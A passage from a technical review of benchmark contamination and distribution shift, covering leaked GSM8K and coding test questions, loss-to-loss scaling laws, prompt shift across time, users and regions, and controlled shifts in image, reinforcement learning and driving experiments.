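To test for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Llemma had almost no drop, though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are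 only part of the explanation. Developers may also train on problems written to resemble GSM8K, or keep the version of a model that scores best on it.

### Leaked and rewritten tests in 2026

Two years later, some models could reproduce much of GSM8K from memory. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a question and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which were in its input. The last column gives the average score if every leaked question counts as wrong.

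| Base model | GSM8K problems leaked | Average on 20 tests | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted score. This is strong evidence that it trained on test questions, but the adjusted score understates its ability. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% because only the 19.9% of problems that it did not reproduce are eligible for credit. It solved about 86% of those problems and 92% of the ones it reproduced. The benefit of memorization could therefore be much smaller than the 74-point drop. It could also be larger than the six-point difference between the two solve rates, because ERNIE may have trained on problems that it failed to write out. Newly written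 problems would give a better estimate.

Developers of coding tests face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that widely used benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared results on SWE-bench Pro with those on DeepSWE, a set of original software tasks. The leading companies' models scored within 30 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, but their scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, down from 39% on SWE-bench Pro.

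VentureBeat suggests that some mid-tier models had benefited from easier and possibly leaked tests. These two causes are hard to separate because nobody matched DeepSWE's difficulty to SWE-bench Pro's the way Zhang and colleagues matched GSM1k's to GSM8K's. A hard enough test would give a weaker model a score of zero even if no questions had leaked.

Slightly changing familiar tasks allows a closer comparison. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two capable recent models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop might come from the modified tasks being harder. Ruling this out would require results for people or for a model that could not have seen the originals.

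The text the models wrote while working is more direct evidence of leakage. On another coding test, an AI judge checked whether the models mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi-K3 did so on one. When asked to harmonize a melody for four voices, Kimi-K3.1-Pro could list all four vocal ranges that the hidden test required, although its instructions contained none of them.

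### Loss on one dataset predicts loss on another

A model's accuracy on a test with leaked questions poorly predicts its accuracy elsewhere. Researchers can instead compare its loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on different texts. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of models saved during training, on general text and on the correct answers to test questions.

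The losses on two datasets, x and y, approximately follow a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model could reach on them with the given training data, however large it was and however long it trained. The formula therefore relates the avoidable parts of the two losses. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

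ln(L_y − E_y) = ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x)

If K = 1 and κ = 0.5, a model that cuts its avoidable loss on x from 1 to 0.25 also cuts its avoidable loss on y from 1 to 0.5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed the law in 2024 after studying one type of model. To find out what determines the curve, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of training at a time and checked whether the resulting models still followed it.

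| What changed | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and versions of The Pile, three large text collections | Large |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into units | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 units | Small |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT, which are transformers, and Mamba, a state-space model | Very small |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
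| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rates, schedules and weight decay | Negligible |

Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved the curve slightly. The large effect of pretraining data agrees with the results for CLIP.

The next table compares Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag consists of questions about how an everyday scene continues. Lower losses are better.

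| Training data | Model | General text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on MMLU are 2.24 and 5.33, respectively. The model trained on C4 does slightly better on HellaSwag, and no training collection was best for everything. General text loss can therefore predict test loss very poorly among models with different training data, though it predicts it well among models with the same data.

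Architecture had a much smaller effect. With FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's average test loss was 0.16 lower than Llama's, even though its loss on general text was slightly higher. A pair of somewhat smaller models showed a similar difference.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues planned to compare two optimizers, Adam and AdamW, but had to leave out most models trained with Adam because they failed to converge. They showed that common settings make little difference, but did not establish that every optimizer would give the same curve. Some models from another team departed from the expected curve despite having the same data and architecture. Those models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, which might explain the difference, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this.

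A predictable loss doesn't guarantee a useful model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the Mamba models never did better than guessing, even though their losses followed the law. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained only small models, none of which had learned to follow users' instructions.

### LENS: later months, other users and other regions

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on earlier users' prompts, but later users may ask for different things. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares three such changes, using the same procedure, LENS, for each. It uses the opening prompts and first replies of about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024.

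Each of the 192 settings pairs a source of training prompts, such as Tokyo, with a target, such as California. For that pair, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on prompts and replies from Tokyo and another, the oracle, on those from California. Both then answered the same 100 Californian prompts, none of which were in the oracle's training data. GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The settings use 27 source datasets, and fine-tuning three base models on each gave 81 models, not counting the oracles.

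For the time comparison, Seegmiller and Preum divided the prompts into 12 equal periods, which they call months. They divided users into eight groups by when each user first appeared and how many prompts that user sent per day. The regions were nine cities and states, including Moscow, Paris and Michigan.

The table gives averages over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar two sets of prompts are, from close to 0 for very different sets to close to 1 for very similar ones. It averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

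| | Later months | Other user groups | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 64 | 56 | 72 |
| Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Lost to the oracle | 44.4% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| Won against the oracle | 37.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Tied | 15.9% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Oracle's share of wins, without ties | 54.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss rate of 73%, which is the average of the three figures for comparisons lost to the oracle. Like relative regret, the loss rate compares a model with one trained for the target, but it shows only how often the model is worse, not by how much, so the figure doesn't mean that accuracy dropped by 73%. If a judge rates every answer from the oracle 8.1 out of 10 and every answer from the other model 8.0, the loss rate is 100%, although the answers are almost equally good. LENS also doesn't measure how well a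 model serves its original users, so a shift gap can't be calculated from these results.

### Why new users seem to matter more than time

The loss rate for other user groups was twice that for later months, although the prompts were slightly more similar. Differences in the training sets explain part of this. An oracle for month 7 trained on prompts from months 0 to 7, and a model that stopped at month 3 trained on months 0 to 3. Half of the oracle's examples therefore came from the same months as the other model's. If M is the last month in the source data and N is the target month, the share of the oracle's examples from months that the other model never saw is

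(N − M) / (N + 1)

The oracle's share of new examples is 50% in the case above and averages about 50% over all pairs of months. For user groups and regions, it is always 100%. The LENS results therefore do not show that new users are a larger problem than the passage of time. But overlap is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the oracle's advantage grew in proportion to its share of new examples, removing the overlap would raise its share of wins over time from 54.5% to about 59%, still far below 98%.

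Better training replies for some groups can't explain the 98% either, because each group served as both source and target, and models trained on another group hardly ever won in either direction. Repetition is a more plausible cause. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts but noticed that high-volume users often sent many variations of the same template. If an oracle was trained on some variations and tested on others, it had almost seen the test questions in advance. Keeping all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set would show how much this matters.

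The user groups are approximate because LENS treats each internet address as one user. A person who writes from home and from a phone may count as two users, and everyone in an office may count as one. Somebody who returns with a new address counts as a late adopter. Late adopters' prompts come from later months by definition, so some comparisons between user groups also include a shift over time.

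Within each kind of shift, loss rates rose as the gap between training and use grew. Qwen2.5-7B trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons in month 7. Among regions, Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts instead of the usual 88%. MAUVE can therefore help rank shifts of the same kind by how much harm they do, but it is a poor guide for comparing different kinds.

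All the models learned from replies by OpenAI models. GPT-4o, which judged the results, is also an OpenAI model, so it may prefer answers that resemble those replies in style, even if users would not. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that AI judges have limitations. Ratings by people from the target groups would be better evidence of how well the models serve those groups.

The three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, had similar results. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, with a loss rate of 89.2% for other user groups compared with 87.8%. But all three learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 to 10,000 examples, which came from a single group or region in two of the three comparisons. Companies that build frontier models can train on prompts from many groups and regions, so few users are likely to write prompts as different from the training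 data as Parisians' prompts were for a model fine-tuned only on prompts from Michigan. Some much stronger models still lost accuracy on changed tasks in the 2026 coding tests, but those tests did not compare users or regions.

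## Experiments that change only the kind of shift

The cases so far differ in task, data and models as well as in shift, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the kind of shift. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) kept the task fixed for each dataset and changed which images went into the training set. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, and found that no method was best under every shift.

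### Three shifts made from shapes and colours

Wiles and colleagues treat an image as a set of attributes, such as an object's shape and colour. One attribute is the label. They write the joint distribution of attributes and images as

P(attributes, image) = P(attributes) · P(image | attributes)

and assume that only the first factor changes. A red square looks the same in training and in use, but red squares may become more or less common. Anyone with labelled attributes can therefore create a shift by choosing which images to sample.

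Suppose a model must name an object's shape, and the test set contains every combination of three shapes and three colours equally often. Each training set below has 900 images. The cells give the numbers of squares, ellipses and hearts.

| Shift | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 294, 3, 3 | 3, 294, 3 | 3, 3, 294 |
| Low-data drift | 148, 148, 148 | 148, 148, 148 | 4, 4, 4 |
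| Unseen values | 150, 150, 150 | 150, 150, 150 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first training set, colour alone identifies the shape in 98% of images. A model that relied only on colour would fall to 33% accuracy on the test set. In the second, colour gives no information about shape, but the model has few blue examples to learn from. If it classifies 96% of red and green objects and 60% of blue ones correctly, it scores 95.5% on the training mix and 84% on the test mix. In the third, the model has to recognize blue shapes without having trained on any.

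All three are X-shifts, like the one on Waterbirds. The first two are also subpopulation shifts, and the third is a domain shift.

The size of the drop also depends on which attribute is the label. On dSprites, a set of simple drawings like those in the example, Wiles and colleagues reversed the task and had models name the colour of shapes absent from training. Every method did this almost perfectly, but naming shapes in an unseen colour was harder. A few pixels are enough to identify a colour whatever the shape, but a network may have learned to recognize shapes partly by their colours.

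### The best method changes with the shift

The methods included pretraining on ImageNet and several kinds of augmentation, which alters the training images. The simplest kind combines random crops with colour changes. Another uses CycleGAN, a network that learns to change an attribute of an image, for example by turning a red square blue. The table summarizes the results across datasets.

| Shift | Best methods | Other methods that helped |
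|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | Pretraining, crops and colour changes |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | CycleGAN, crops and colour changes, most domain generalization methods |
| Unseen values | Pretraining, crops and colour changes | CycleGAN, DANN, other augmentations |

CycleGAN works well against spurious correlations because it can generate combinations missing from the training data, such as blue squares. It cannot learn to generate a colour that never occurs in training, which may be why it helped less with unseen values.

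The results differed between datasets. Under unseen values, pretraining was best on the simpler images, but augmentation or DANN was best on Camelyon17's tissue slides. On iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, the best models were a vision transformer and a simple four-layer network. Colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues had found that random colour changes considerably raised accuracy on the same slides, so the effect may depend on the type or strength of the colour changes.

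### Several shifts at once

A new hospital may have both an unfamiliar scanner and a different mix of patients. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended the experiments to such combinations. They used five datasets with labelled attributes, including drawings, celebrity photographs and pictures of clothes. Each dataset has one label and three other attributes they could shift, which allows 9 single shifts, 18 combinations of two different shifts and 6 combinations of all three. This gives 165 source–target pairs across the five datasets, and three natural datasets bring the total to 168. Jeon and colleagues evaluated 26 algorithms on these pairs, using more than 100,000 models.

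Accuracy generally fell further as the number of shifts increased. The main exception was spurious correlation, which lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts combined. Adding another shift to it hardly lowered accuracy further, possibly because accuracy was already low. In the example with three shapes, a model that relies only on colour already scores no better than chance, so making large objects rare would not lower its accuracy further.

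The evidence for this exception comes mainly from dSprites and the celebrity photographs, because Jeon and colleagues could not match the sizes of the training sets on the other datasets. On Shapes3D, for example, they had 65 training images for spurious correlation and 624 for low-data drift. The correlations were also extreme, since only 1% of the training images broke the pattern, or about two of the 227 celebrity photographs. A weaker correlation might not dominate the other shifts.

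OoD-Bench, a 2022 comparison by Ye and colleagues, divides shifts into two kinds. In a diversity shift, test examples have features that never occurred in training, such as unseen colours. In a correlation shift, a feature occurs in both training and test data but relates differently to the label, as when colour is no longer linked to shape. Low-data drift fits neither description well. According to Jeon and colleagues, OoD-Bench found that most methods for out-of-distribution data remained vulnerable to spurious correlations.

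Bissoto and colleagues combined both kinds of shift in their experiment with coloured squares. They varied how often the colour matched the label in training, from 52% to 80% of images, and measured how steeply performance changed with that share. When the test squares followed the training pattern, the slope was 1.17 on familiar subtypes and 0.98 on new ones. When the colours no longer followed that pattern, the slopes were 1.22 and 1.10. New subtypes reduced the effect of the misleading colour by 10% to 16%. This is surprising, since one would expect a model to rely more on colour when it does not recognize the object. Bissoto and colleagues did not find the cause.

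The slopes were at most 0.14 when the test images had no squares or had squares in new colours. The models had therefore also learned useful features of the objects, and the correlation was harmful mainly when the test images contained the misleading colours.

### Does a remedy for one shift work for another?

Jeon and colleagues report that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, even if its developers designed it for only one. This is compatible with Wiles and colleagues' finding that the best method differs between shifts, because a method can help under every shift without always being the best. If method A raises accuracy by 8 points under one shift and 4 under another, and method B raises it by 5 and 9, both methods help under both shifts, but A is better under the first and B under the second.

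Some of the shared benefit is also a gain in ordinary accuracy. Every augmentation method that Jeon and colleagues tested raised accuracy even when the training and test images had the same mix of attributes. The training sets had only 49 to 1,600 images, so anything that reduced overfitting would probably help under any shift. Such a gain need not increase effective robustness.

Jeon and colleagues do not give a correlation for the tendency. It is automatic for 6 of the 26 methods, which are pretrained vision-language models, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, that they used without further training. Each dataset's test images are the same under every shift, so these models' accuracy cannot change from one shift to another.

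For the other methods, the published averages allow a rough check of whether success on controlled images carries over to natural ones. Across 20 trained models and methods, average accuracies on the controlled and natural datasets correlate at only 0.28 when networks train from scratch and 0.49 when they start from pretrained weights.

Among the natural datasets, the correlation for networks trained from scratch is 0.85 between iWildCam and the satellite images, but 0.22 between iWildCam and Camelyon17 and 0.15 between the satellite images and Camelyon17. The 0.85 falls to 0.48 when three methods that did badly on both datasets are excluded. A method that fails on one dataset is therefore likely to do badly on a similar one, but success on one is weaker evidence of success on the other.

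The table shows how the benefit of augmentation changes between controlled and natural data.

| Average accuracy | Controlled, from scratch | Natural, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4% | 53.9% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| ResNet50, a larger network | 60.1% | 52.6% | 82.6% | 67.8% |
| Four augmentation methods | 69.8% | 51.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% |

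Augmentation beat ResNet18 by more than seven points on controlled data but did worse on natural data when trained from scratch. With pretraining, it appears to gain almost seven points on natural data, but this may come from using a larger network. Jeon and colleagues write that all methods used ResNet18, but on iWildCam the augmentation methods needed exactly as much memory as ResNet50 and more than three times as much as ResNet18. Compared with ResNet50, augmentation gained only half a point.

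The gap was even larger for the vision-language models, which averaged 82.3% accuracy on controlled data and 32.2% on natural data. Most of the controlled tasks use everyday categories such as "square" or "dress", whereas the natural ones require specialist knowledge of tissue, wildlife or land use. Results on controlled data are therefore weak evidence about natural data, even when the shifts have the same name.

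None of the controlled experiments changes the correct label for an image, so they cannot show whether a remedy for an X-shift also works for a Y|X-shift. Wiles and colleagues did add random errors to the labels, and the methods' relative performance changed little. But uniform errors at a moderate rate do not change which label is most common for a given input, unlike the change in incomes between California and Puerto Rico, where the ranking of models also changed.

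### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards for its actions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step into five parts:

P(s, o, a, s′, r) = P(s) · P(o|s) · P(a|s,o) · P(s′|s,a) · P(r|s,a,s′)

Here s is the current state, o is what the agent observes, a is its action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. A shift can change any factor. If it changes P(s′|s,a), for example, the same action in the same state has a different result. At the start of an attempt, P(s) describes where the agent begins.

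Wibowo and colleagues trained three common algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a target on a 30×30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 attempts, they changed one part of the process and let the agents learn for another 150. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 attempts before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| After shifting the agent's view by one cell in each direction | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
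| After making the obstacles move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| After moving the agent's starting side | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| After rounding the numbers used to choose actions | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| After changing the sizes of the rewards | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

The ranking changed with the source of the shift. PPO did best after the change in view and worst when obstacles moved, while DQN did the opposite. Results varied widely between the five runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Because the changes have no common scale of severity, the table also cannot show which source of shift is hardest in general.

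PPO's success rate rose slightly after the change in view, but it would have been higher without the change because PPO was still improving beforehand.

Wibowo and colleagues also measured the immediate effect of each shift and found changes of no more than two points. But each success rate in this calculation is an average over the previous 50 attempts, so one failure can lower it by at most two points. Even an agent that began failing every attempt would show the same small drop at first.

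In RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, the ranking of two methods for controlling a robot hand also changed with the kind of shift. The methods, PIE-G and SGQN, had training success rates of about 86% and 89%, which Wibowo and colleagues estimated from published graphs. After large colour changes, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After large changes in camera position and angle, the rates were 16% for PIE-G and 51% for SGQN.

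The same benchmark shows two ways a weak method can look stable. VRL3 had a training success rate of about 90% on the robot hand but scored zero under both small and large colour changes, so comparing only the two changed conditions would show no loss. In a driving simulator, DrQ lost 40% of its score in the hardest weather and SRM lost 51%, but SRM started with a much higher score and still scored 45 compared with DrQ's 23.

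### Driving data split in three ways

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict a vehicle's path by dividing the same collection of about 45,000 traffic scenes in different ways. One test set contained the scenes with the most background road users (those that do not affect the vehicle's behaviour), who were then removed. Another contained the scenes most relevant to safety, and a third contained distinctive road layouts, many of them long, straight roads.

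Each model made six predictions per vehicle. The table gives the distance in metres between the vehicle's true final position and the closest prediction, with the change from familiar scenes in brackets. The naive model used only the vehicle's past movement and had no map or information about other traffic.

| Model | Random split | Background road users removed | Safety-relevant scenes | New road layouts |
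|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.33 (+1%) | 2.94 (+21%) | 2.36 (+11%) | 2.93 (+8%) |
| AutoBot | 2.50 (−1%) | 3.34 (+27%) | 3.35 (+21%) | 3.46 (+37%) |
| MTR | 3.32 (0%) | 3.93 (+21%) | 3.52 (+11%) | 3.49 (+8%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 (+1%) | 5.45 (+23%) | 4.14 (+8%) | 4.56 (+17%) |
| Naive | 10.69 (+1%) | 12.76 (+12%) | 11.29 (+3%) | 7.68 (−5%) |

Unlike in the grid experiment, the ranking was the same in every column, although the size of the losses varied. The ranking depended more on the error measure than on the shift. AutoBot came second by final error but fourth or fifth by average error along the path, and it had the lowest collision rate throughout. Navarro and colleagues combine five measures into a quality score relative to the naive model, weighting familiar and new scenes equally. On the split by road layout, AutoBot narrowly overtook Wayformer on this score, largely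 because its collision rate was about a third of Wayformer's.

They also calculate a stability score, which compares each model's errors with those of the same model trained on the random split. The rankings by quality and stability were almost opposite, and the naive model was the most stable. Navarro and colleagues point out that a weak predictor may lose little accuracy because its accuracy was low to begin with. On new road layouts, the naive model's error fell but was still more than twice Wayformer's.

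The naive model ranks first in stability only because of the split by road layout. On the other two splits alone, it would rank fourth of five. The result on road layouts may also be partly luck, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. The naive model's final error on this split was about 8 metres on both familiar and new layouts, compared with nearly 11 metres on the random split. Both splits divide the same collection, so easier scenes in one part should leave harder scenes in the other. The naive model therefore probably happened to train better on the road layout split.
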